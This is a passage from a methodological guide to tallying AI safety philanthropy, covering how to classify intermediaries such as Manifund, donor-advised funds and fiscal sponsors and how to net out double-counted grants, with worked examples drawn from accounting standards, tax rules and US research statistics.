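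An adviser could object that this understates its contribution, because without its advice the client might have kept the money or given it to another cause. That may well be true, and the total money moved is a reasonable first measure of an adviser's influence, though it includes gifts that clients would have made anyway. But two advisers can influence the same gift, so their totals can overlap. Pollard reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, and that in July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which itself recommends grants, to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell could each fairly include the same money in their totals. Most of that money has nothing to do with AI safety, but the totals of two AI safety advisers could overlap in the same way.

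### Three official tests

Accountants and tax officials have long used tests to decide when an intermediary's money counts as someone else's. Those tests serve other purposes, so an analyst can borrow from them but shouldn't adopt any of them whole.

Under US accounting standards, an intermediary's status depends on whether it has "variance power", meaning that it can redirect the money to another beneficiary without anyone's approval. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets the standards, ruled in 1996 that if a donor explicitly grants an intermediary variance power over a gift for a named third party, the intermediary counts first as a recipient and then as a donor in its own right, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Without that power, a charity collecting for named beneficiaries is normally an agent. Under a draft standard described in the Journal of Accountancy (1998),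 it would record the donations as an asset and a matching liability, with no revenue.

If a charity's accounts show money as a liability to a named project, the money was almost certainly a pass-through. Recording it as revenue is only weak evidence that the charity was the original donor, because a charity that runs a donor-advised fund also has legal control of the money and records it as revenue. A tally based on the accounts would therefore credit such charities with their donors' gifts.

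The standards make an exception when the giver and the beneficiary are the same. The Council on Foundations (2025), an association of US grantmakers, cites a worked example in which a nonprofit transfers money to a community foundation and names itself as the beneficiary. The money remains the nonprofit's asset, even if the foundation has variance power. An AI safety organisation that places its reserves with a foundation in this way has not made a grant, and the money is not new funding when it comes back.

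US tax law uses an earmarking rule in its test of whether a charity has broad public support. A charity generally passes if at least a third of its support counts as public, and gifts from any one donor count only up to 2% of its total support. According to the IRS notice, this cap does not apply to gifts from another publicly supported charity unless a donor to that charity earmarked the money for the recipient. The test also treats gifts from certain related people and bodies as coming from one person, much as the household rule does.

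This measures how concentrated a charity's funding is, and the result depends heavily on attribution. In an invented example, a charity receives $900,000 from one donor and $1,000 from each of 100 others, for a total of $1 million. If the large donor gives directly, only $20,000 of the $900,000 counts as public support, which comes to 12% of the total. If the donor gives through a donor-advised fund, the whole $900,000 normally counts, and public support rises to 100% even though the same people gave the same amounts.

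Treasury and the IRS recognised this problem in Notice 2017-73. They were considering rules for how charities calculate their public support. A charity would have to treat a payment from a donor-advised fund as coming from the donor who funded the account. If the charity holding the account did not name the donor, the recipient would have to treat that payment and all its other anonymous gifts as coming from one person.

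The notice asked for comments on this proposal but did not make it law, and taxpayers could rely only on a separate part about charitable pledges. The Council on Foundations objected that the public-support proposals were too broad and would burden charities. The rules Treasury proposed in the Federal Register's *Taxes on Taxable Distributions From Donor Advised Funds Under Section 4966* (2023) concerned a different question. Even in the 2017 notice, officials did not always attribute a fund's payments to the donor. They declined to treat a donor-advised fund's payment towards a gala ticket as if the donor had paid the charity directly.

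The tests and the household rule give different answers about the same payment:

| Payment | Variance power | Earmarking rule | Notice 2017-73 proposal | Household rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund to a project it chose | Fund | Fund | Fund | Fund's donors |
| Fiscal sponsor to a project the donor named | Sponsor or donor, depending on the agreement | Donor | Donor | Donor |
| Donor-advised fund to a project | Account provider | Account provider | Account's donor | Account's donor |

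The 2017 proposal comes closest to the household rule. However, it treated all anonymous gifts as coming from one person, which suits a tax test better than a tally. In a tax test, the rule gave charities that wanted credit for public support a reason to find out who their donors were. In a tally of the whole field, it could create a huge fictitious donor, so it is useful only as an upper limit on concentration.

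### Manifund, programme by programme

Manifund fits several classes at once, so any total labelled "Manifund" needs breaking up before it goes into a tally.

| Activity | Class | Original donor | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors with donated budgets | Regranting, mostly from a pool | Programme's donors | Regrantor |
| Self-funded regrantors | Fiscal sponsor or payment service | Regrantor | Regrantor |
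| Direct donations to projects | Fiscal sponsor or payment service | Person donating | Person donating |
| Sponsorship and payments for other funders | Fiscal sponsor or payment service | Other funder's donors | Other funder |

Manifund's best-documented programme is regranting from donated budgets. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million since the programme began, from 22 regrantors to 201 projects. For 2025, it lists 146 grants worth $2.0 million, from a budget of $2.1 million. Manifund had raised $2.25 million when it announced its first ten regrantors for that year, each with at least $100,000. The 5% it asks donors to contribute towards its own costs would roughly explain the difference between the amount raised and the budget, although the announcement gave only the amount raised by then.

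The "2025" programme ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Its 2026 grants add up to about $840,000 of the $2.0 million total, so counting the full amount under calendar year 2025 would overstate that year's grants from the programme by nearly three-quarters. A few of the grants have nothing to do with AI safety, such as those for organ donation and a drug trial aimed at reducing the need for sleep.

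Regrantors belong in the recommender column. Forethought, which researches the transition to superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors, including $200,000 from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Listing them as donors would suggest five independent supporters, even though the same few donors may have supplied all five budgets. A regrantor's grants also shouldn't be attributed to the regrantor's employer. Aidan O'Gara makes grants at Longview, but Manifund gave him a separate budget partly so that he could back projects that Longview might not want to endorse publicly.

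Manifund's donors can support the programme as a whole, add to a particular regrantor's budget or nominate a regrantor of their own. Money for the whole programme is pooled. A donor who funds one regrantor should get credit only for that regrantor's grants, and donors who fund the same budget should share the credit in proportion to what each gave.

Manifund has a newer option, called self-funded regranting, for people with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026. Despite the name, this is pass-through, because the donor chooses the recipient while Manifund provides the fiscal sponsorship and makes the payment. The distinction between pass-through and regranting will blur as Manifund asks employees of AI companies to fund part of their own regranting budgets. For example, an employee who supplied $40,000 of a $100,000 budget would be both a donor and a recommender for every grant from it.

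The two sources are not yet easy to separate using public records. Manifund's grant index lists the date, regrantor, project and amount, but not the source of the budget. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described a $25,000 grant to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, as about half of his remaining regranting money. Another regrantor wrote that they had "donated $50k via Manifund" to the same organisation, which could mean a donated budget or personal money, so an analyst would have to ask.

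Project pages list direct donations alongside regrants. Lightcone raised $238,000, of which $135,000 came from four regrantors in the 2025 programme. The remaining $103,000 has to be attributed to its own donors, because applying the regranting programme's mix of donors to the full $238,000 would credit the programme's donors with other people's gifts.

Some of the payments that Manifund handles for other funders are investments or loans rather than grants. Jueyan Zhang of AISTOF has arranged investments of $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon, and a $400,000 loan to Ink & Switch. Manifund's general policy is to return repayments and profits to the account of the person who made the investment or loan, who can then spend the money again. If an analyst records the loan as a grant and Ink & Switch repays it, the analyst will count the same $400,000 twice when it goes to another project.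 Loans and investments therefore need a separate label from the start.

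## Assembling the payments and finding what is missing

After sorting the intermediaries, an analyst can start recording payments in a flow table, with one row for each payment, including payments between intermediaries. Each row needs the payer, payee, final project, amount, commitment date, payment date, purpose, class of intermediary and source of the information. The table also has columns for the original donor, the recommender and the source of wealth.

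Much of this layout already exists. 360Giving, a British charity, helps grantmakers publish their grants in a common format, and its *Reference* sets out the fields. Ten are compulsory, including the award date, the amount awarded and identifiers for the funder and the recipient. Optional fields record how much the funder has paid so far and where the data came from. The identifiers are worth copying because a charity's registration number normally stays the same when its name changes.

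The rows below use the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommendations and two Manifund pages: the announcement *Manifund 2025 Regrants* and the index of regrantors' grants.

| Field | Tallinn's grant | Moskovitz's grant | Gifts to Manifund | Manifund's grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Tallinn, or a body paying for him | Moskovitz, or a body paying for him | Unidentified donors | Manifund |
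| Payee | Ashgro | Ashgro | Manifund | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| Final project | AI Safety Camp | AI Safety Camp | Various, chosen by regrantors | LessWrong and other Lightcone projects |
| Amount | $90,000 | $137,000 | $2.25 million | $25,000 |
| Date committed | 2026 round | 2026 round | Before the 2025 announcement | April 2025 to June 2026 |
| Date paid | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
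| Purpose | General support | General support | AI safety regranting | Support for Lightcone's projects |
| Class (payee's role) | Fiscal sponsor | Fiscal sponsor | Regranting, mostly from a pool | Final recipient |
| Source | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Survival and Flourishing Fund | *Manifund 2025 Regrants* | Manifund |

Even these rows take some judgement. SFF's single entry for AI Safety Camp lists two donors and two amounts, so it becomes two rows. It also includes a $28,000 matching pledge from Tallinn, which needs a separate row marked as conditional because he will pay only if other donors give. Some entries also need splitting by payee. In 2025, for example, SFF divided $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program equally between two charities. SFF names the source of each grant but not the account or organisation that pays it.

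The class describes the payee's role in that payment. Lightcone Infrastructure is the final recipient of the $25,000 that Marius Hobbhahn chose to give it. But in SFF's 2026 round, it also receives money on behalf of two other projects, Missing Measures and GD Research.

### What intermediaries receive

Like Manifund's index of regrants, most databases of AI safety grants list what organisations give away but not where they got the money. An analyst has to piece together an intermediary's income from other organisations' lists of grants.

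The best place to begin is by searching the large funders' databases for grants to the intermediary. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. It doesn't list the payer, so a match shows who recommended the grant but not which client paid for it. Searching only the AI category would also miss some income, because Open Philanthropy filed grants to Longview Philanthropy under global catastrophic risks and under building capacity to deal with them.

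Some intermediaries name their donors. EA Funds' *Institutional Funding* identifies Open Philanthropy as the organization's largest institutional donor, so an analyst knows where to look for the amounts. However, EA Funds ran several funds, so a gift to it did not necessarily go to the LTFF.

US tax returns are better for identifying the legal payer. Private foundations list their grants on Form 990-PF, and public charities that make grants to organisations list them on Schedule I of Form 990. funder-graph's *Methodology*, the documentation for an open-source database of these returns, describes several problems with the data. Form 990-PF has one table for grants paid that year and another for grants approved for future payment. A grant approved in 2025 and paid in 2026 can therefore appear on both years' returns, and adding the two tables together counts it twice. Some foundations list their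 grantees in an attachment that the electronic file leaves out. The form also usually gives only a recipient's name and address, so funder-graph's software has to infer which organisation it was, with a target of 90% accuracy for its least certain matches. The database excludes payments to named individuals, which matters because many small AI safety grants go to independent researchers.

Schedule B, on which a charity reports its large donors to the IRS, would be the most direct source. A public charity can normally withhold those donors' names and addresses from the public, but the amounts are generally open to inspection unless they would identify a donor. An analyst can therefore sometimes match a contribution of an unusual size to a grant in a funder's database. Private foundations have to disclose their contributors' names, but most regranting bodies are not private foundations.

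Recipients can fill some of the gaps by naming both the donor and the intermediary. *Grants & Donors* (2026), published by ACDC, a group that works on illicit finance, lists $22,000 from "Open Society Foundations, via POGO Action", with the grant's dates and purpose. An analyst can use that entry to record the intermediary's payment and identify the donor behind it. AI safety grantees that list only an adviser could easily name the donor and any intermediary too.

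An intermediary's accounts can show how much of its income is untraced, even if they don't name any donors. Over a year, its income must equal its grants, plus its running costs, plus any increase in its reserves. For example, if a fund grants $4 million, spends $300,000 on running costs and adds $500,000 to its reserves, it must have received $4.8 million. If funders' databases account for $3.1 million of this, the other $1.7 million goes into the table as a row with an unidentified payer. Leaving that row out would overstate the known donors' shares. The method works badly for a fund inside a larger charity, as the LTFF was, because the charity's tax return combines the fund's money with everything else.

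Policy Cures Research's *Funding flows* describes a survey of global health research spending that labels money going into intermediaries "inward" and money coming out "onward". The survey's onward data is incomplete because some intermediaries report little or no onward funding. The same labels would help in an AI safety flow table, where the inward data is usually the incomplete part.

### Repeated records and repeated payments

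Two records can overlap because they report the same payment, as when a grant appears in both a foundation's database and its tax return, or because they describe successive payments of the same money. Duplicate reports should become one row that cites every source. Successive payments should stay in separate rows because both transfers happened, but the total should count the money only once.

Comparing the payers and payees usually shows whether two records describe the same payment or successive ones. If both match, and the dates and amounts are close, the records probably describe one payment. If the payee in one record is the payer in the other, they may describe successive payments.

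Candid, a US nonprofit that processes about three million grants a year, handles duplicate reports by ranking its sources. According to Candid's *Grants data fact sheet*, a complete list from the funder replaces data from tax returns, and either replaces news reports. Candid handles regranted money separately, by leaving some grants out of its overall totals.

Replacing whole records makes sense with millions of grants, but an analyst making a smaller tally can take the best information from each source. A funder's own list usually has better information on a grant's purpose and the project behind it, while the tax return is better on who paid and how much they have paid so far. Replacing a Good Ventures tax record with Coefficient Giving's entry for the same grant would lose the payer's name.

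Lightspeed Grants recommended some money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) or a related body had already paid out as Speculation Grants, which applicants can receive before a round ends. SFF attributes this money to Lightspeed in its total for recommendations, but to whichever body paid it in its total for distributions. Adding Lightspeed's figure from the recommendations total to the payer's figure from the distributions total would count the money twice.

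Manifund's public ledger shows two donations that were apparently of the same $100. An account owner received $100 for a project called Calibration City, made a $100 "cash to charity transfer", and gave $100 to Sentinel, a forecasting group. The account later received $5,000 for Calibration City and withdrew $5,000 to a bank. That withdrawal was probably the owner collecting the grant, so it shouldn't be listed as a second grant in the flow table.

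### How 360Giving marks regranted money

360Giving's *Following the money* reported the same problem in British grant data. The charity's data standard could not distinguish a grant for regranting from an ordinary grant, so £1 million regranted in one area could look like £2 million. The data also made funding seem to go to large organisations, often with London offices, when the final recipients might be small local groups.

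360Giving had tried a partial solution in its COVID-19 Grants Tracker, launched in March 2020. The tracker flagged grants to organisations known to be funders and let users exclude those grants. But 360Giving had to add the flags itself, and it wanted the information to come from the funders.

360Giving has since added a field called "For Regrant Type", announced in *Launching a new way to identify regranting*. A thread about the update on its forum dates from November 2022. The organisation funding an intermediary fills in the field with one of seven codes from 360Giving's *Guide to regranting*. The codes cover ordinary regrants, transfers through networks, match funding, collaborations between funders, fiscal sponsors, endowments, and grants that are only partly for regranting. The code for partial regranting would be useful in AI safety, where an organisation such as FAR.AI both does research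 and makes grants.

The codes can't replace the classes in the flow table. A contribution to a general appeal counts as an ordinary regrant if the donor has no role in choosing recipients, even though the appeal mixes many donors' money. Donor-advised funds and advisers also have no code.

More importantly, the field marks only the payment into an intermediary. The final recipients do not appear in that record's structured data, and the intermediary does not use the code for its own grants to projects. The funder that fills in the field may itself have received the money from someone else, so the code does not identify the original donor. Intermediaries can name their donors in a grant programme's title, and 360Giving planned to look for a better method. The main grants sheet in its current *Reference* still has no dedicated field for an intermediary's donors. Some older grants also lack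 codes because not all funders have updated them.

### What Trace includes

Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026, is the closest thing to a complete list of AI safety grants. *Announcing Trace* reports that it covers $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients, going back to 2003. Anyone can download the data, so it is a convenient starting point for a flow table.

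Neither the announcement nor Manifund's description of Trace's sources mentions regranting, double counting or a marker for grants between intermediaries, so the $2.8 billion total may include some dollars more than once. Trace's code is public, so users can check how the total is calculated before relying on it.

Trace's data is worth checking for double counting because its sources may overlap. It takes data from Coefficient Giving, EA Funds and Manifund, so it could include both a grant to an intermediary and the grants that intermediary made with the money. It also uses both SFF's list and Tallinn's own record of donations, and both FLI's list of grants and FLI's tax returns, so the same payment could appear twice unless the software matches the records.

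For funders that don't report their grants, Trace includes Manifund's best guesses, marked as estimates. These help give a rough picture of the field, but an estimated total for a whole fund doesn't identify the payees that a flow table needs. It could also overlap with individual grants that Trace collected from recipients' disclosures. AI assigned most of the cause-area labels, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate.

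After downloading the data, an analyst should first list every organisation that appears as both a funder and a recipient, much as 360Giving did for its tracker. The list will include some false positives. FAR.AI, for example, would appear because it makes grants, but the money SFF recommended for it in 2026 was for general support.

### Gaps in records that look complete

A grant can be listed under the sponsor that received the money rather than the project it was for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, is the receiving charity for $851,000 in SFF's 2026 round, all of it for two projects, AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program. Open Philanthropy listed a $74,557 grant under Longview Philanthropy, and only the grant's title shows that it supported the researcher Kacper Kowalczyk.

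The sponsor can also change after the announcement. For a $117,000 grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism, SFF's 2025 announcement lists the Centre's own US charity as the recipient, while SFF's full list shows Effective Ventures Foundation USA. An analyst who matched records only by payee could count this grant twice.

Recommendations are easy to mistake for payments. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced $34.33 million in recommendations for 2025, it had paid out only $6.15 million. Another $9.71 million was in pledges that depended on matching donations. The *AI safety funder bulletin* still lists $35 million for SFF as donated in 2025. Recommendations can also be too low. SFF recommended $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, which had already been awarded a Speculation Grant of $433,911.

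Multi-year grants make the dates harder to interpret. Most amounts in Candid's database are payments, but when a funder reports the amount it has authorised, Candid records the full amount in the year of authorisation. In that case, a $5 million grant authorised in 2020 and paid over five years would appear as $5 million in 2020.

The $22.7 million on Epoch AI's own list of funders is one-third of Coefficient Giving's three-year commitment of $68 million, so it is probably the first annual instalment. An analyst who did not separate commitments from payments might record them as two grants totalling $90.7 million.

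Some grants are missing from the public lists. The compiler of the *bulletin* did not know the total of Coefficient Giving's non-public grants. AISTOF had not reported how much it had paid out, so the *bulletin* appears to have based its $10 million figure on the $30 million that AISTOF had raised over three years. The *bulletin*'s $3 million for the LTFF is also uncertain, since the fund had not published a payout report for a long time. Manifund publishes its grants but refers sensitive ones to other funders, as *Announcing Manifund Regrants* explains, so those grants will not appear in its ledger.

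Tax returns fill some of these gaps, but slowly. A foundation reports its 2026 grants on a return it files in 2027, and the IRS publishes the return some months later. Candid's US data is usually complete about two years after the year ends, so the 2026 data should be complete around the end of 2028. Until then, an apparent fall in a foundation's giving may only mean that some of its grants have not reached the database.

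## Counting each dollar once

In a flow table, a donor's gift to a fund and the fund's grant to a researcher appear in separate rows, even when they record the same money. Netting means leaving one of the two out of the total. Analysts do this in several ways, and a donor's share can differ considerably between two methods that produce the same total.

### Four netting methods

In a hypothetical field, donor D gives 60 directly to projects and 5 to a regranting fund, F. The fund grants 10 to projects. Half of that is D's money, and the other half comes from many small donors whose gifts are not publicly listed. Three other donors give 10 each to projects. The true total is 100, of which D gave 65, the small donors 5 and the other three 30. Adding up the published grants gives 105, because D's 5 appears under D's name and again within F's 10.

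The simplest correction is to drop D's grant to F. The analyst can instead keep D's grant and drop the part of F's grants that D paid for, which leaves F with the 5 that came from small donors. A third option is to count only payments to final recipients.

Clerkin (2025) explains in *3 pitfalls to avoid when analyzing the dollars going to your cause* that Candid's researchers remove any grant to an organisation that also appears as a grantmaker in the same data, because such a grant "often indicates" regranting. This filter requires no knowledge of individual funds.

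| Method (invented figures) | D | F | Other three | Total | D's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No netting | 65 | 10 | 30 | 105 | 61.9% |
| Drop D's grant to F | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 60% |
| Drop D's part of F's grants | 65 | 5 | 30 | 100 | 65% |
| Count only payments to final recipients | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 60% |
| Candid's filter | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 60% |

All four methods get the total right. Under the household rule, D's correct share is 65%, because D gave 65 of the 100. The 60% figure is also useful, but it counts only what D paid to projects directly. Any measure built on shares, such as the Herfindahl index (the sum of all donors' squared shares), changes with the method used.

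Let p be D's direct grants to projects, f its gift to the fund and N the true total. D's share is p/N if the analyst drops the gift and (p + f)/N if the analyst reduces the fund's grants instead, so the gap is f/N, or 5 percentage points here. With no netting, the share is (p + f)/(N + f), which always lies between the other two. An analyst who drops D's gift and then calculates shares by payer name therefore gets the total right but understates D's share by more than an analyst who does no netting.

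The three methods that give 60% don't always produce the same result. If the small donors' gifts to F were also in the table, the raw sum would be 110. Dropping only D's gift would leave 105, while Candid's filter and counting only final payments would still give 100.

Another option is to drop all of F's grants and count only what F received. Clerkin recommends something close to this for people who want to know what US private foundations give, which is to exclude public charities, governments and individual donors from the search. This suits a question about foundations, but it leaves money out of a tally of a whole field. In the invented field, D would have 65 out of 95, or 68.4%, because the small donors' 5 would be excluded along with F.

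### How published tallies have done it

The chart in Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* excludes Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's figures and shows the LTFF's own grants in full.

The survey's estimates of AI safety spending in 2023 are $46 million for Open Philanthropy, $30 million for SFF and $4.3 million for the LTFF. The LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and McAleese estimates that about two-thirds of the LTFF's grants were for AI safety, so roughly $2 million of Open Philanthropy's money reached AI safety projects through the LTFF. If the $46 million excludes this money, moving it from the LTFF to Open Philanthropy raises Open Philanthropy's share of the three funders' total only slightly, from 57% to 60%, but nearly halves the LTFF's share, from 5.4% to 2.9%.

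An analyst should subtract only the $2 million, not Open Philanthropy's whole $3.1 million gift, from the LTFF's AI safety grants. The rest of the gift presumably went to other causes, as did the rest of the LTFF's budget. Subtracting the whole gift would credit the LTFF's other donors with $1.2 million of AI safety giving when they provided about $2.3 million.

McAleese's correction also covers only one of the LTFF's large donors. McAleese notes that SFF had given the LTFF significant amounts too, but mentions no similar adjustment for SFF. The survey's list of other funding sources includes about $1 million a year from members of Giving What We Can, who have pledged at least 10% of their income to charity. The LTFF is one of the funds Giving What We Can lists for its members, so anyone who adds that $1 million to the chart is probably counting some of the LTFF's money twice.

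Two tallies of giving in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and has funded much of AI safety, avoided counting the same money twice in opposite ways. Tyler Maule's *Historical EA funding data* excluded from GiveWell's figures the money that Open Philanthropy and EA Funds had directed through it, since those funders' own records already included it. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), an update by another author, kept GiveWell's grants and deleted the duplicates from Open Philanthropy's and EA Funds' lists.

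The update's author argued that Maule's method removes too much. As far as the author could tell, Maule had deleted every GiveWell grant that listed Open Philanthropy as a donor, even if other donors had contributed. In an invented case, GiveWell makes a $10 million grant with $2 million from Open Philanthropy and $8 million from other people:

| Correction (invented) | Open Philanthropy | GiveWell | Total |
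|---|---|---|---|
| Delete GiveWell's whole grant | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
| Delete Open Philanthropy's gift | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Reduce GiveWell's grant by $2 million | $2 million | $8 million | $10 million |

The criticism is right about deleting whole grants, but subtracting only Open Philanthropy's part from GiveWell's figure for a grant gives the right total and keeps Open Philanthropy's contribution visible. Maule may even have done this in some cases, because the original post says only that it excluded the funds Open Philanthropy and EA Funds directed, not every grant they had contributed to. The update's method works well for its main purpose, tracking how much money each cause receives over time, but it is worse for a tally of donors because it makes Open Philanthropy look smaller and GiveWell larger.

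This kind of matching requires itemised grants. After readers' comments, the 2025 update of *Historical EA funding data* replaced Open Philanthropy's figures for 2024 and 2025 with totals that better reflected its unpublished grants. One reader thought that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. The update also added figures for Longview and for Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. The new figures were more complete, but an analyst can't search a lump sum for duplicates and has to estimate the overlap.

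### Organisations that regrant and do their own work

Candid's filter works badly for an organisation like BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and has also started making grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists BlueDot as a funder, with no grants in 2025 and an expected $4 million in 2026.

Suppose a foundation gives BlueDot $10 million in both 2025 and 2026 (an invented figure), and in 2026 BlueDot spends $6 million on its courses and regrants $4 million. Without netting, the 2026 total is $14 million. The filter removes the foundation's whole 2026 gift because BlueDot is now a grantmaker, leaving only the $4 million of regrants. In 2025 BlueDot made no grants, so the filter would have kept the full $10 million. The filtered data would show funding falling by 60% when it had not changed.

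Even very small regranting programmes can cause this error. BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes one such programme. If its grants were in the data, that $50,000 would be enough to make the filter remove a $10 million gift.

Candid uses a rough rule because it handles too many grants to examine each one, but AI safety has few enough intermediaries for an analyst to split the payments by hand. If the donor said how much was for regranting, as with Open Philanthropy's $12 million for FAR.AI's grants, the analyst can use that amount. If the gift was for general support, the analyst can subtract the organisation's onward grants from its income and count the rest as money for its own work. In the invented case, BlueDot would be the final recipient of $6 million and an intermediary for $4 million, which adds up to the correct $10 million.

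The line between the two isn't always clear. BlueDot's rapid grants now also cover events and BlueDot community building, so a grant to someone running a BlueDot event pays an outsider to advance BlueDot's own programme. Either label is acceptable for the total, as long as the money is counted only once.

### Fees and running costs

Netting becomes slightly harder when an intermediary keeps some of the money. Suppose that fund F still receives 10, half of it from D, but spends 1 on staff and grants only 9. There are now two correct totals:

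| Total (invented) | D | Small donors | Other three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What donors gave | 65 | 5 | 30 | 100 |
| What projects received | 64.5 | 4.5 | 30 | 99 |

Dropping D's gift to F gives 99, the amount that projects received. Dropping D's half of F's grants instead gives 65 + 4.5 + 30 = 99.5. This figure includes D's half of F's running costs but not the small donors' half, so it matches neither what projects received nor what donors gave. To measure what donors gave, the analyst has to add the missing 0.5.

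For most purposes, a tally should use what donors gave and record the intermediary's running costs as a payment to the intermediary. A grant to a laboratory pays for its accountants and rent as well as its researchers, and few people would subtract those costs from AI safety funding. An intermediary's running costs similarly pay for the work of choosing good grants. If a fund covers several causes, only the part of its costs that relates to AI safety should count.

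Some donors pay an intermediary's running costs through a separate grant. The intermediary never passes that money on, so it should stay in the total, but both Candid's filter and a rule that drops all gifts to intermediaries would remove it.

Fees will rarely change a large donor's share much, but they make records harder to match. Software that looks for identical amounts will not match a donor's gift with the slightly smaller grant that a fund makes from it.

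### Money held over to a later year

If D gives F its 5 in December and F grants it in March, the two records fall in different years. Dropping D's gift counts the money in the year projects received it, while reducing F's grants counts it in the year D gave it. Either method works if the analyst applies it consistently. But if the analyst drops D's gift from one year's tally and reduces F's grants in the next, the 5 appears in neither year.

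Maule ran into a version of this problem when the total for global health in 2021 came to about $400 million. This looked low because GiveWell alone had reported directing more than $500 million, including money from Open Philanthropy and EA Funds. Maule suggested two reasons. GiveWell's reporting year ran until the end of January 2022, and Open Philanthropy listed $26 million of global health grants that January. Open Philanthropy might also have committed money in 2021 but paid or recorded it months later, though Maule had not yet confirmed this. If so, removing the money from GiveWell's 2021 figures made the 2021 total too low, and the same money was counted in Open Philanthropy's 2022 figures. A total for both years would have been about right.

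The 2023 calculation for the LTFF has the same weakness, because it assumes that the LTFF spent Open Philanthropy's $3.1 million in the year it arrived. The LTFF granted $6.67 million in 2023 and planned to spend $8.4 million in 2024, so some of the money may have paid for grants in 2024. The fund's balances at the start and end of 2023 would help show whether it did. Without them, an average over two or three years is safer than a single-year figure, particularly when funding is growing quickly and a large December gift can distort the annual comparison.

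Pledges can also cause the same dollar to be counted in two different years. A funder might announce $5 million over ten years and later publish the individual grants that fulfil the promise. Clerkin writes that Candid always keeps pledges labelled as pledges because it is virtually impossible to tell whether the funder has paid them. Candid's researchers therefore analyse pledges separately or leave them out. An AI safety tally can treat multi-year commitments the same way.

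### Intermediaries missing from the data

Dropping a gift to an intermediary is safe only if the intermediary's own grants are in the table. If F published nothing, the available records would total 95, with 65 from D and 30 from the other three. Dropping D's gift to F would reduce this to 90, even though nothing had been counted twice. Counting only payments to final recipients would cause the same error.

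Candid's filter correctly keeps D's gift because F does not appear as a grantmaker in the data. The small donors' 5 is still missing, but the analyst may be able to recover it from F's accounts and enter it as unattributed money.

Grants that are only partly published are harder to count. Suppose the data include only 6 of F's 10, perhaps because they leave out payments to individuals. Candid's filter would drop D's gift because F now appears as a grantmaker, and the total would fall to 96. The analyst can fix this by adding a row for the missing 4 and then netting as usual. In AI safety, AISTOF needs this correction because its public grants through Manifund are only part of what it has given.

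A tally can also omit organisations at the start of the chain. A reader of the 2025 update pointed out that many national giving organisations, which raise money from donors in one country, send it on through evaluators such as GiveWell. Adding those organisations to a tally that already includes GiveWell would mostly count the same money twice. The analyst should check where a funder sends its money before including its total.

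### How US research statistics handle the problem

Government statisticians deal with the same problem on a much larger scale. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation, surveys universities about their research spending every year in its *Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) Survey*. A university that wins a grant and passes part of it to another university reports the whole amount, and the other university reports its part too. If the first university passes on $2 million, the national total includes that $2 million twice.

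Universities reported $117.7 billion of research spending for the 2024 fiscal year, including $5.8 billion that they had passed to other universities, so about 5% of the total was counted twice. They also reported spending $6.0 billion received from other universities, though in principle the two amounts should match. Incomplete answers may explain some of the difference. NCSES's *Imputed amounts for total and federally financed higher education R&D expenditures* shows that the agency had to estimate $666 million of the $5.8 billion. Comparisons of gifts into AI safety funds with grants out of them are likely to show mismatches too, probably larger ones.

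NCSES leaves the repeated money in the survey, so each university's figure includes all the research money that passes through its accounts. It removes the repeated money when it compiles national totals. NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) subtracts, from 1998 onward, the money that universities pass to one another. The agency later extended the subtraction to money that universities pass to businesses, nonprofits and others. This lowered its estimate of university research by about $0.4 billion for 1998 and about $2.5 billion a year for 2012 to 2015.

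The extension shows how double counting depends on what is in the data. Businesses and nonprofits do not answer the university survey, so the money universities pass to them appears there only once. But the national totals also draw on separate surveys of businesses and nonprofits, where the same money can appear again. Similarly, a gift to an AI safety fund may need no correction in a tally based on one foundation's database, but it will need one once the analyst adds the fund's own grants.

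The university survey also supports counting running costs. Its definition of research spending includes indirect costs, such as administration, even when the outside funder does not reimburse them, and it counts the university as the source of the unreimbursed part. An AI safety tally could do the same for a fund whose fees do not cover its costs, by crediting the shortfall to whoever pays it. The survey also excludes payments to ordinary suppliers from the money that universities pass on. A fund's bill for accounting software should likewise count as a running cost, not a grant.

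The survey records the source of the money separately from the organisation that handed it over, which is its most useful feature for a tally of donors. Federal money that reaches a university through another university still counts as federal. An analyst applying this to the invented field would drop D's gift to F from the total, keep F's 10 of grants, and credit 5 of that 10 to D in the original donor column. D's share is then 65%, even though the analyst used the netting method, which seemed to give 60%. The payer column still shows F, so no information is lost.

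This is the best general method for AI safety funding because the analyst can correct the total and assign credit in separate steps. It also makes errors easier to find. If the amounts credited to original donors, plus a line for unattributed money, do not add up to the netted total, some money is missing or still counted twice.

Even in the survey, the method works less well for nonfederal money. A university that receives a foundation's money through another university reports it under "all other sources", so the survey doesn't show which foundation it came from. NCSES now calculates its adjustments separately for each institution, for survey years from 2010 onwards, to estimate the original sources more precisely. The problem is limited because the federal government supplied about $9.0 billion of the $10.5 billion that universities passed on in 2024. AI safety funds have no comparable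 single source for most of their grants. In the invented field, F's records might show that D supplied half of the fund's income but not whose money paid for any particular grant, so the analyst needs a rule for dividing each grant among the donors.

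## Dividing a pooled fund's grants among its donors

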